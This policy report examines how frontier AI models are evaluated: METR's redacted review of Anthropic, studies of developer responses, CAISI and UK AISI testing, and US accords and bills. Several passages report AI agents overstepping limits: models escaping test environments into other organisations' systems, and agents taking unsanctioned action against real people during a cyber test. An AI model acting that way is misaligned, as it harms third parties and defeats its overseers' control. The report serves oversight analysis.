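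METR's staff held about 15 interviews and saw a lot of internal data, including measurements from training, the computing power used for it, benchmark scores for internal models, Anthropic's own analyses of the speed-up, and forecasts for a future model. METR called the access unprecedented, in a passage quoted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) adds that Anthropic could decline individual requests, and that METR neither asked for nor received access to try the unreleased models itself. METR therefore relied on Anthropic's records of what those models could do.

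Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR said it would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast. The main evidence readers can see comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks into one number.

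| Analysis | Growth since October 2025, compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| METR's main analysis of Anthropic's models | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval: 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Alternative choices in the analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

At 1.9 times the old rate, Anthropic would have made nearly two years of progress in one, while at 1.1 times it would barely have sped up. The confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, and METR thought most of the alternative analyses fitted the data about equally well. To explain the lower figure of 1.4, METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated what its models could do, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

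The index alone is therefore consistent with anything from almost no acceleration to nearly a tripling. METR settled on "around twice" partly because of other evidence, much of which is not public.

METR guessed, with substantial uncertainty, that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. On the simplest reading, if the pace rose from 1 to 2, AI accounts for 0.8 of the increase and everything else for 0.2. METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation. It gave little weight to informal polls in which Anthropic's staff said, on average, that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their work. In May, METR had similarly objected that the staff survey in Anthropic's February Risk Report provided little evidence about the overall level of risk, because of its sample size, framing and coarse questions.

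According to Mowshowitz's summary of the report, METR also found no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns that would keep progress from accelerating further. This may be the most important conclusion for anyone planning next year's safety tests, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of various bottlenecks.

### What Anthropic removed, and what readers can check

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from the assessment. METR could state its highest-level conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR recorded this reason without endorsing it, according to Brinsa, and told readers they would have to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

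METR was allowed to say that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's own findings depended on them. It published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, and says that the table or the text describes every redaction that mattered to its conclusions. Readers can therefore tell which conclusions rest on published figures and which depend on hidden evidence, and trust the latter less, but they cannot check whether METR interpreted the hidden evidence correctly. Some descriptions are also limited because METR found a few redactions hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to protect.

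Hiding the evidence matters more because the evidence does not point clearly in one direction. METR reports that much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain about it. The METR team was not unanimous on the main estimate. Another qualified team might read the same files and arrive at 1.4 or 2.5.

Anthropic has a serious reason for the redactions. If METR had seen which methods were speeding up Anthropic's research, publishing them could help competitors go faster, and Anthropic has been calling for the industry to slow down. But the redactions also protect Anthropic's commercial lead, and outsiders can't tell how many of them the safety argument would justify.

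The House of Commons business committee asked Anthropic for the unredacted report. In a letter dated 4 December, Pip White (2026), Anthropic's head for the UK and Ireland, refused, saying the information was commercially sensitive and could speed up other developers' work. White wrote that Anthropic broadly agreed with METR's conclusions and accepted that the redactions made METR's work hard for others to verify.

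The committee's chair, Liam Byrne (2026), replied the same day. Byrne accepted the reasons for not publishing such material but argued that the committee could still see the report in confidence, and asked for a confidential copy by 11 December. Byrne's argument is stronger. A copy that only the committee could read would not speed up any competitor unless someone leaked it, and Anthropic had already trusted METR with the same evidence. MPs may lack the expertise to interpret training data, but they could appoint someone who has it.

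Ajeya Cotra described the wider problem in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), six weeks before METR's report appeared. Cotra works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity. She argued that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" was premature, because the study of how people could lose control of AI is young and has no settled methods for measuring the risk. A financial auditor's signature is useful partly because other accountants know roughly what the auditor checked. AI evaluators have no such shared procedure, so readers need to see more of the evidence, and experts need to debate it in public before anyone can write good standards.

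Even with these redactions, the public learned more about Anthropic's estimate of the speed-up from AI than the company's public report had made clear. That report, from August, described the speed-up as significant, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that in the private version Anthropic gave a central estimate just below 2, which it thought more likely too high than too low, but added that the true figure could plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the main indicators in the private version, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two".

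METR disagreed with Anthropic more directly in a companion paper, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic could have removed non-public facts from this paper too, but METR still published a conclusion the company may not have welcomed.

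### The 2025 review of Anthropic's pilot report

A year earlier, METR had been much happier with Anthropic's redactions. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) examined Anthropic's argument that its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models posed very little risk of sabotage, meaning harmful actions a model takes on its own that contribute to a later catastrophe. METR read both the redacted and unredacted versions of the report. It also saw an internal review by Anthropic's stress-testing team and asked whether any employee had blown the whistle about the report.

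Anthropic asked METR to comment publicly on the redactions under four headings:

- how much Anthropic had removed, and of what kind
- whether METR agreed with the stated reasons
- whether the redactions struck a fair balance between Anthropic's interests and the public's
- whether anything removed affected METR's disagreements with the report

METR found that the redactions were fairly small and that Anthropic had marked each one where it occurred. The redactions covered technical details, such as how Anthropic trained its models and filtered their training data. METR thought that publishing any of these details would have done little for transparency or safety, or would even have done some harm. The only group of redactions that affected METR's assessment of the report's claims concerned how much more computing power had gone into Opus 4 than into an earlier model, and how Opus 4.1 differed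 from Opus 4. METR recommended that Anthropic summarise the missing information, and the final report included some of it.

Anthropic answered many of METR's criticisms before publication. An earlier version of the review listed 17 minor issues and 6 significant ones, and the published version listed 9 and 3. METR gave both sets of numbers in a footnote. Without that footnote, a reader might have assumed the published list included every problem METR had found in Anthropic's case.

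The comparison is imperfect because in 2025 Anthropic redacted its own report and METR judged the result, while in November 2026 Anthropic redacted METR's report. The 2025 question was also easier, because both sides thought Opus 4 was too unreliable at long, complex tasks to be very dangerous, and METR could point to public evidence for that. Assessing the speed of Anthropic's research depends much more on internal facts. Still, the 2025 method would have helped in 2026, because a judgement from METR on whether each important redaction was justified would have told readers more than Anthropic's one general reason does.

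### Whether findings change anything

A fully published finding may still have no effect. Apollo Research warns that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if the findings have little influence on companies' decisions.

The best evidence on published evaluations and how developers respond to them comes from *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, a Belfer Center study that Stephen Casper and three colleagues published on 18 November 2026. They collected 449 evaluation reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026. The reports contained 1,120 distinct findings about frontier models.

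Most of these findings did not call for a response. The researchers classified 211 as adverse, meaning that the finding came from empirical work, concerned an identifiable model or developer, and might be a credible safety hazard by the standards of developers' own frameworks. Of these, 179 met the researchers' preset criteria for significant risk. The researchers then looked for a "specific and proportionate" response to each one. To count, a response had to be a particular measure, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access. The company also had to document it publicly and explicitly credit the finding.

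For 154 of the 179 findings, or 86%, the researchers found no such response. That leaves only 25 for which they did.

Governments did not do much more. The researchers found some policy uptake for 40 of the 211 adverse findings (19%), but only one case involved binding action.

Developers may have acted on some of the 86% of dangers counted as having no response. Suppose Larkfield reads Brightwater's report and retrains the filter within a week. The study would count this as no response if Larkfield told nobody, or if it announced "improved biology safeguards" without mentioning Brightwater. Companies may have good reasons for silence, since describing a repair can show attackers where the weakness was. Developers had also had only a few months to respond to the most recent findings.

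If developers quietly fixed half of the other 154 findings, they would have dealt with 77 + 25 = 102 of the 179, or 57%. To reach 90%, they would have had to quietly fix about 136 of the 154. Nobody outside the companies knows which figure is closer to the truth, so a customer or regulator who reads about a serious weakness in Heron has to guess whether Larkfield fixed it.

The study also depends on the publication rights described above, because a finding that a developer blocked or redacted would not appear among the 1,120. If developers mostly block the findings they don't intend to act on, the true rate of response would be lower than the study suggests.

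Some findings lead to a documented change. For example, after SecureBio's early warning about GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI strengthened the model's refusals, and SecureBio retested the model and reported the results of both tests. But such a case would count under the Belfer Center researchers' definition only if OpenAI itself published the change and credited SecureBio for it.

### A duty to respond

Casper and colleagues compared AI evaluators with oversight bodies in food, drugs, energy, transport and finance. They concluded that AI needs similar formal mechanisms for responding to findings, fixing problems and checking the fixes. Larkfield and Brightwater could write a basic version of these mechanisms into their contract.

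The first part would be a deadline. Researchers who find flaws in ordinary software often give the company about 90 days before they publish. That would be too long for a model due out in two weeks, so Larkfield might have to answer a serious finding before release and any other finding within 30 days. Brightwater could hold back dangerous details until the deadline, but would then publish the finding whether or not Larkfield had answered. If Larkfield missed the deadline on something urgent, Brightwater would need a way to reach Larkfield's board. Charnock and colleagues also want clear ways for embedded evaluators to escalate a concern.

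By the deadline, Larkfield would have to either fix the problem or publish its reason for not fixing it, along with the name of the executive who accepted the remaining risk. A refusal can be reasonable, since Brightwater may have made a mistake, or a stricter filter might block thousands of biology students to stop a handful of harmless answers.

Brightwater would then test the fix. Repeating the 8 wordings that beat the filter would not be enough, because Larkfield could have blocked just those 8. Brightwater would need new ones. If the filter still let through 8% of them, the chance that 20 independent attempts would all fail is

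0.92²⁰ ≈ 19%

so a short retest could easily make a useless repair look successful. With 100 new attempts, the chance falls to about 0.02%. The retest should also use the version that customers will get. Kalkar and colleagues argue that evaluators should attach each finding to a specific version of a system and reassess it when the developer releases an update.

The last part would be a public record that stays open until someone resolves each finding. For Heron, it might look like this:

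| Finding | Larkfield's response | Retest | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 of 100 wordings got past the biology filter | New filter after 12 days | 1 of 100 new wordings got through | Partly fixed |
| Heron completed 21 of 100 planning tasks, above the line of 15 | Refused: Larkfield considers the grading too lenient | A third team will grade the same outputs | Disputed |
| Larkfield switched off part of the monitoring for a week | None by the deadline | None | Unresolved |

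When Anthropic revised its sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026, METR (2026) published reviews of both versions, with an appendix on how the reviews differed. Readers could see both METR's final opinion and how it had changed.

Responding to every serious finding would probably not overwhelm developers' safety staff. In the Belfer Center figures, 179 significant findings appeared over 42 months, or about four a month for the whole industry. That number would grow as evaluators got more access, but so far it has been small for companies of this size.

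A stronger objection is that a duty to respond makes each finding more burdensome for the developer, which may then let evaluators see less. Larkfield could avoid the third row of the table by never showing Brightwater its monitoring records. A contract could reduce this risk by requiring refused requests to be listed in the same public record, though Larkfield could still decline to sign it. Brightwater also could not stop Heron's release if Larkfield left a serious finding unanswered, because only the law could give it that power.

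## Testing by government institutes before release

The two main government testing bodies, CAISI in the United States and UK AISI in Britain, still test only the models that developers agree to hand over. Neither can order a company to hold back a model, though a government could give a tester legal power over releases.

### From the agreement to the feedback

CAISI tests models under agreements with individual developers. It signed the first two, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024, when it was called the US AI Safety Institute. The agreements gave it access to each company's major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that these agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests or include other frontier developers. In December 2024, the British AI Security Institute announced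 that it and the US institute had jointly tested OpenAI's o1 model before deployment.

CAISI later renegotiated both agreements to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. On 5 May 2026, CAISI announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, bringing the total to five companies. Meta and Amazon, which also publish safety frameworks, were not among the five.

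Suppose Larkfield signs an agreement with CAISI too. CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), whose *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* describes how the tests work. Larkfield would give CAISI access to Heron before release, probably including a version with safeguards reduced or removed, as developers frequently do. CAISI would mainly test whether Heron could help with cyberattacks or with biological or chemical weapons. Experts from other agencies could take part through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group CAISI convenes on AI and national security, and some testing could happen in classified settings. The testers would then tell Larkfield what they had found, and Larkfield would decide what to change, because the agreements support only "voluntary product improvements".

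This feedback can be useful. OpenAI has said that its work with NIST produced insights into two new vulnerabilities, as CyberScoop reported.

By 5 May CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some on unreleased models. The announcement does not break down this total by company or result, so outsiders cannot tell how often CAISI found a serious problem or how often a developer fixed one.

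It is also hard to tell from the total how thorough the tests were. CAISI gets $10 million a year, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story. If it had received that much each year since August 2024 and spent it all on these 40 evaluations, each would have cost about $440,000. That is within the range Brundage and colleagues estimated for the lowest of their four audit levels. The true figure is probably lower because CAISI has other work to pay for, although staff from other agencies may have contributed some time.

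### A secret test of hacking ability

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), that added a second route for government testing. It gave several agencies 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring how well AI models can hack. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".

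A developer can then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The order makes this voluntary and rules out using these provisions to create a compulsory licence or clearance for new models.

Thirty days would be a big improvement on the three working days that UK AISI had with Claude Opus 4.6, but it is a maximum, so Larkfield could offer three days and still comply with the order. The full 30 days contain only 20 to 22 working days, which barely meets the 20-day minimum suggested in the EU's code of practice. The Congressional Research Service also warns of gaps in coverage if major developers decline to take part or the government defines covered models too narrowly.

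The White House finished the details of its voluntary AI safety tests in early August. *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* (Rozen, 2026) reported that an official did not immediately explain what the tests would measure or how the government would report the results. The framework was still unpublished in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The nonprofit Protect Democracy Project sued for documents about it and reached an agreement with the government that month, but the administration then declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

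The government has good reasons to keep the test questions secret, but those reasons do not apply to the rest of the framework. It could publish how long a test should last, who sees the results and what happens if they are bad without helping anyone hack a system.

### CAISI's reports and staff since May

CAISI has also become less open about American models. In June the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials had told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while the government put the order into effect (cited in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*). By August members of Congress were asking why the reports had stopped.

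CAISI has continued to publish some of its work. In July, it and UK AISI released NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which found that Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was behind the leading American models. CAISI has also assessed GLM-5.2, another Chinese model. NIST is inviting comments until February 2027 on CAISI's draft advice on measuring uplift. This advice could help with disputes like the one over Heron's 12 completed tasks.

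CAISI's publications therefore show how well some Chinese models hack, but not how the latest American models did in its pre-release tests. Confidentiality may explain part of the difference. Moonshot planned to let anyone download Kimi K3, so CAISI did not need a private agreement to test it. But confidentiality cannot be the whole explanation if officials did order the pause.

Changes of leadership have made CAISI's work harder. In April 2026 a new director lost the job within days, and the next one resigned after a few months. The head of NIST has been filling in since. CAISI's yearly budget is about an eighth of UK AISI's and a seventh of what METR raised in six months. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give CAISI more money and support, which suggests at least one developer sees some benefit in testing by a stronger institute.

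The administration has also renamed CAISI. The center's NIST page is titled *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, and newer documents use those initials.

### UK AISI's test of Claude Mythos Preview

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has tested frontier models since November 2023 in areas critical to national security and public safety, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. It also researches how to keep models under human control, so its remit is somewhat broader than CAISI's. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and restricted it because of its hacking ability. UK AISI's published evaluation of that model gives more detail than CAISI has recently given about any American model.

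One of AISI's two kinds of test was the "capture the flag" challenge, in which a model has to break into a system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Mythos Preview succeeded in 73% of attempts at expert-level challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025.

These challenges test separate skills, but a real attack can involve dozens of steps across many computers. UK AISI therefore built a simulated company network called The Last Ones. Taking it over requires 32 steps, which the institute estimates would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

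UK AISI concluded from these results that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended business systems once it had access to the network. It could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended systems, because the simulated network had no active defenders and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. The testers had also told the model to attack, so the results show what it could do under direction but provide little evidence of what it would do unprompted.

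Other limits mean the test may have understated the model's ability. As in UK AISI's other network tests, performance was still improving at the 100-million-token limit. Mythos Preview failed a second simulation, Cooling Tower, which involves industrial control systems. But it got stuck in the part with ordinary office computers, so the failure is little evidence of how well it can attack industrial systems.

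In May, UK AISI tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). The newer version was probably better, but ten attempts are too few to show by how much. If the two versions were equally good at The Last Ones, a gap at least as large as the one between the earlier version's 3 and the newer version's 6 would still occur by chance about 37% of the time.

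It is not clear whether any of this affected Anthropic's decision to restrict the model. UK AISI had early access, according to the law firm Stephenson Harwood's *That Mythos moment*, so its staff could have warned Anthropic privately before 7 April. But the institute published its evaluation after the announcement and did not discuss the decision. It instead advised organisations that might be attacked to install security updates, control access and keep good logs.

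Government testers can also cause harm themselves. In August the AI Security Institute disclosed that AI agents had taken "sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations" during one of its routine cybersecurity tests. The agents ran on models from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to MLex's *OpenAI, Anthropic incident prompts UK evaluation overhaul as AI risk shifts* (2026), and the institute changed its testing procedures as a result. Its public funding did not prevent the kind of failure that OpenAI had in July.

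### What government testing adds and lacks

The biggest advantage of government testers is that they can use classified information. Suppose Heron writes a plan for making a biological weapon. Brightwater's biologists could judge whether the plan was scientifically sound, but a government expert might also know which step a real terrorist group had failed at, and could check whether Heron solved it. Larkfield could not hire someone to do this, and the government could not legally tell Brightwater which step it was. However, nobody outside government could reproduce the result.

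Government testers also need no fee from the developer, so in the inequality for Brightwater, an honest failing report would cost them no income. They can still lose access, as UK AISI did with Anthropic's Mythos 5.1.

A permanent institute can also run the same tests for years and detect trends that a tester who saw only one model for a week would miss. In November 2025 UK AISI estimated that AI models' cyber capabilities were doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had shortened this to 4.7 months, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*. At the first rate capabilities nearly triple in a year, and at the second they grow almost sixfold. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded the faster trend. This growth matters for release decisions because a safeguard that looks adequate in January may be too weak by summer.

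The three government routes have different strengths, but none includes a power to block a release.

| | CAISI agreements | US order of June 2026 | UK AISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main risks tested | Cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons | Cyberattacks | National security and public safety |
| Time before release | Set privately with each developer | Up to 30 days before trusted partners get the model | Varies; three working days for Claude Opus 4.6 |
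| What the public sees | Recently, assessments of Chinese models | The order, but not the tests or the framework | Selected results, such as those for Mythos Preview |
| Power to block | None | None | None |

ABC News contrasts this with car safety. The US government crash-tests cars itself, sets national standards and publishes the data, so a buyer can look up the result for a particular car. A hospital that wants to use Heron could not look up CAISI's assessment of it.

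The focus on national security also leaves gaps. CAISI's instructions are to concentrate on "demonstrable risks", which fits weapons and hacking better than slower or less certain dangers. A model could pass every test in the table and still give bad medical advice or encourage a teenager's eating disorder. Developers' own release gates mostly leave out such harms too, so government testing tends to repeat developers' checks and miss the same harms.

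### Independence from politics

A government institute that is independent of AI developers can still depend on politicians. The US government has several interests in AI companies besides safety, and some of them conflict.

The government also buys products from the companies whose models it tests. On 5 June, three days after the order on testing, Trump signed a memorandum directing national security agencies to work with companies to make the most advanced models "broadly available" to agency staff. As customers, agencies have a good reason to want honest tests, but an agency waiting for a powerful model may also dislike a finding that would delay it.

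The government also wants American companies to outcompete foreign ones. According to NIST, CAISI's duties include guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by other countries and helping to ensure American dominance of international standards. A report that an American model had failed a safety test would make both jobs harder. This might be one reason CAISI's recent public assessments are of Chinese models, although the public evidence can't distinguish it from the other explanations.

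The government's dispute with Anthropic shows the third interest. The company asked for assurances that the military would not use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. On 25 September 2026, a federal appeals court upheld the designation by two votes to one. In October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). A court in California had ruled in August that a parallel designation, under a different law, was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

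The dispute shows that the government can have strong views about a company for reasons unrelated to the safety of its models, but it doesn't show that CAISI has treated Anthropic's models unfairly. CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, and the dispute began over how the military could use Claude. Bias is a bigger worry for the hacking test, because the NSA decides whether Anthropic's next model crosses a secret threshold, and the NSA is part of the Pentagon, which is fighting Anthropic in court. Outsiders would have no way to tell if the NSA were too harsh on Anthropic or too lenient with a supplier the Pentagon preferred.

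On 12 June, three days after Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, the Commerce Department sent the company a letter requiring a licence to export or transfer Fable 5 and Mythos 5, with penalties for violations (Axios' *Scoop* (2026)). According to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026), the order barred access by any foreign national, including those living in the United States, so Anthropic cut off every customer to be sure of complying. Anthropic called the order a misunderstanding. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, the government did not publish the order. Anthropic later put newer Fable models on general sale.

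So the US government can sometimes take a model off the market, even though its testers cannot. It did so here without publishing any test results or explaining what Anthropic would have to change, and outsiders cannot tell whether CAISI's testing contributed to the decision. The episode could make developers more cautious with CAISI. If Larkfield lets CAISI test Heron without safeguards, the results might reach officials elsewhere in the same department who can stop Heron's sale. One could also argue that a test is not worth much if its results can have no consequences. Publishing the criteria for such orders would help with both problems, since Larkfield would know in advance which results could lead to one.

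CAISI is also moving closer to the White House. In October the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials there, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which relayed a report by The Information. A White House official attributed the plan to poor coordination with the Commerce Department. By November CAISI's officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office, two former officials told the Associated Press. Critics fear that the White House could alter or mute findings to please the industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring CAISI more influence and money, both of which it needs. Requiring CAISI to publish at least a summary of every test by a fixed date would make interference easier to spot.

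UK AISI is also part of a government. It says its work with Anthropic, OpenAI and Cohere forms part of broader agreements between those companies and the British government, and ministers may not want a bad test result to jeopardize the rest of a deal. Its detailed report on Mythos Preview is some evidence that it can publish uncomfortable findings, but Anthropic was already saying publicly that the model was dangerous, so the report did not contradict the company. A report that found a model more dangerous than its developer had claimed would be stronger evidence.

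The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA both sets the standard for covered models and judges models against it, with no outside expert to catch its mistakes. It proposes bringing in federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, as assessors. These centres already have secure buildings and staff with security clearances, and they do not depend on money from AI developers. They could catch technical errors in a test of Anthropic's next model, but the Pentagon, which Anthropic is suing, would choose them, and government agencies would still make the final decision.

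## Pledges and laws that require outside review

Nearly all outside testers, including government institutes, METR and Apollo Research, test models by invitation. The European Union had already begun to require outside review when the White House, Congress and several US states began considering it in 2026. The table compares a signed pledge, the two kinds of review in a bill before the US House of Representatives, and the EU's code of practice.

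| | White House accord | FRONTIER Act: yearly audit | FRONTIER Act: ongoing verification | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Voluntary pledge | Bill | Bill | Voluntary code that supports a binding law |
| Who must comply | Six signatories | Developers with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years | Developers with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years | Signatories with models that pose systemic risk |
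| Who approves the reviewer | Nobody outside the company | Nobody in advance; the law sets conditions | A Commerce Department official, by licence | Nobody in advance; the code sets conditions |
| How often | No fixed interval | Every year | Continuously | For each model, with exceptions |
| Who pays | Not fixed | The developer may pay | The developer hires the verifier | Not fixed |
| What the public sees | No duty to publish | A redacted report | Reports go to the government, with rules on redaction | Summaries, where these help reduce risk |
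| Cost of a breach | None | Up to $1 million per violation per day | Up to $1 million per violation per day | Fines under the AI Act of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Can anyone stop a release? | No | Only by an emergency order | Only by an emergency order | The European Commission can restrict or withdraw a model |

In all four cases the developer picks its own reviewer, though for ongoing verification it must pick a licensed one. None of the four would require Larkfield to get outside approval before releasing Heron.

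### The White House accord

President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new term for AI. OpenAI and some of the other signatories had recent incidents to explain. Mascellino (2026) notes in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that Anthropic had reported four cases in which its models reached the internet from a test environment and entered other organisations' systems without permission. Meta had also disclosed an incident during testing.

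The accord fills a single page, plus a page of signatures, and commits each company to four layers of control:

- **Internal controls.** The company monitors its models' abilities and alignment during training and deployment, and makes sure that they do not hack into systems or enter them in unintended ways.
- **An internal team.** Its members check that the controls work and that staff fix any problems.
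- **An external auditor or evaluator.** This outsider independently assesses whether the controls, monitoring and detection are "operating as intended".
- **A board committee.** Independent directors receive reports from everyone above and make sure the company deals with the problems they find.

The third layer is narrow. Suppose Larkfield designs its monitoring to check 1% of Heron's sessions, and it does. An auditor could correctly report that the monitoring operates as intended without asking whether 1% is enough. The auditor also would not have to test Heron's ability to help make a weapon, or to give an opinion on its release.

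According to Free Press Journal's *Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety Accord* (2026), Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Jensen Huang for Nvidia and Elon Musk for xAI. Microsoft and Amazon are not among the six. A White House statement in December lists SpaceX in place of xAI. SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026, so the two names probably refer to the same AI business. The difference could still affect the fourth layer, because if SpaceX is the party, the committee that oversees xAI's models would come from the board of a company that also launches rockets.

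The accord has no penalties. Basu reported that Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing". Amodei told reporters it was only "a start". The signatories acknowledged that it might eventually make sense to turn the measures into law.

Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the accord does not define who may carry out an assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. A firm could help design Larkfield's controls, agree to examine only some of them, and then issue a favourable report on its own work. Desai wants minimum qualifications, disclosure of commercial relationships and independent review of the auditors' work. Desai's company sells accredited AI audits and would probably gain from such rules, but the omission matters because two signatories could both claim to have met the third layer after assessments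 of very different quality.

On 3 December, after the companies met the administration's AI task force, the White House announced the first deadlines in a statement quoted in the Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. By 31 December 2026, each company should form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce how it will introduce the internal controls. Minimum standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies "will aim" to have their board committees review compliance by the same date. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, points out that there is no deadline for the auditors to finish.

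An auditor hired on 31 December would start a month before the minimum standards are due, and a committee that met at the end of January would have results from at most about 20 working days of auditing. METR needed 11 weeks at Anthropic to study a single question. The first board reviews will therefore probably show whether each company has appointed people and written procedures, but provide much less evidence about whether the procedures work.

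### What the states have done

California, New York and Illinois have enacted frontier AI laws that focus on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). California's law, SB 53, requires large developers to describe the extent to which outside evaluators took part in assessing a new model, but a developer that used none could probably comply by saying so.

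Illinois's SB 315 goes further by requiring yearly independent audits from 2028. The delay gives auditors time to hire staff and agree on methods, but it is long by the industry's standards. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Fable 5 within about four months in 2026, so developers may release and replace several generations of models before the first audit.

Under California's SB 813, the state designates verifiers and developers choose whether to use them. In an early version of the bill, certification would have helped developers defend themselves in some injury lawsuits. Such an incentive can attract companies that would not otherwise take part. It also makes lenient verifiers more valuable to developers, just as lenient credit rating agencies were valuable to banks that wanted top ratings before 2008.

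Another California measure, AB 1405, concerns a public registry of AI auditors. A registry helps people find out who an auditor is, but being listed is not evidence that an auditor is competent or independent. Connecticut has chosen a pilot, which commits the state to less and could reveal problems before a larger scheme begins.

### The FRONTIER Act

The most developed federal proposal is the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which three Republicans and three Democrats introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and gives larger developers more duties.

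Large developers would have to publish a safety framework that meets government minimum requirements and hire a third party every year to audit whether they followed it. The auditor would need experience with experts in frontier model safety. Neither side could have a financial interest in the other, although the developer could pay the auditor. This audit resembles the yearly review that Anthropic already commissions, except that Larkfield could not cancel it.

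Very large developers would also have to hire an independent verification organisation, a private body licensed by a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office, the verifier could see unredacted records at any time. It would judge whether the company's safeguards were good enough, while the yearly audit checks only whether the company followed its own rules.

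The bill's standard for "good enough" is that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose Heron has a 1-in-2,000 chance of contributing to a disaster that costs $1 trillion. The expected harm is

$1 trillion / 2,000 = $500 million

If Heron's expected benefits are $2 billion, it passes. If the chance of disaster is instead 1 in 400, the expected harm is $2.5 billion and Heron fails. No evaluation available today could reliably tell those two chances apart, and Larkfield would supply much of the evidence on benefits. The standard also lets a more profitable or useful model carry more risk, even though the people a disaster would harm may not be the ones who benefit.

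The thresholds leave gaps too. A company counts as large only if it meets both the revenue and spending thresholds, so one that spent $3 billion on models it never sold would escape the yearly audit. Companies use some of the most worrying models only internally. The Under Secretary could raise the thresholds for computing power, revenue and spending but could not lower them. If better methods made it possible to train a dangerous model with a tenth of the computing power, Congress would have to change the law to cover it.

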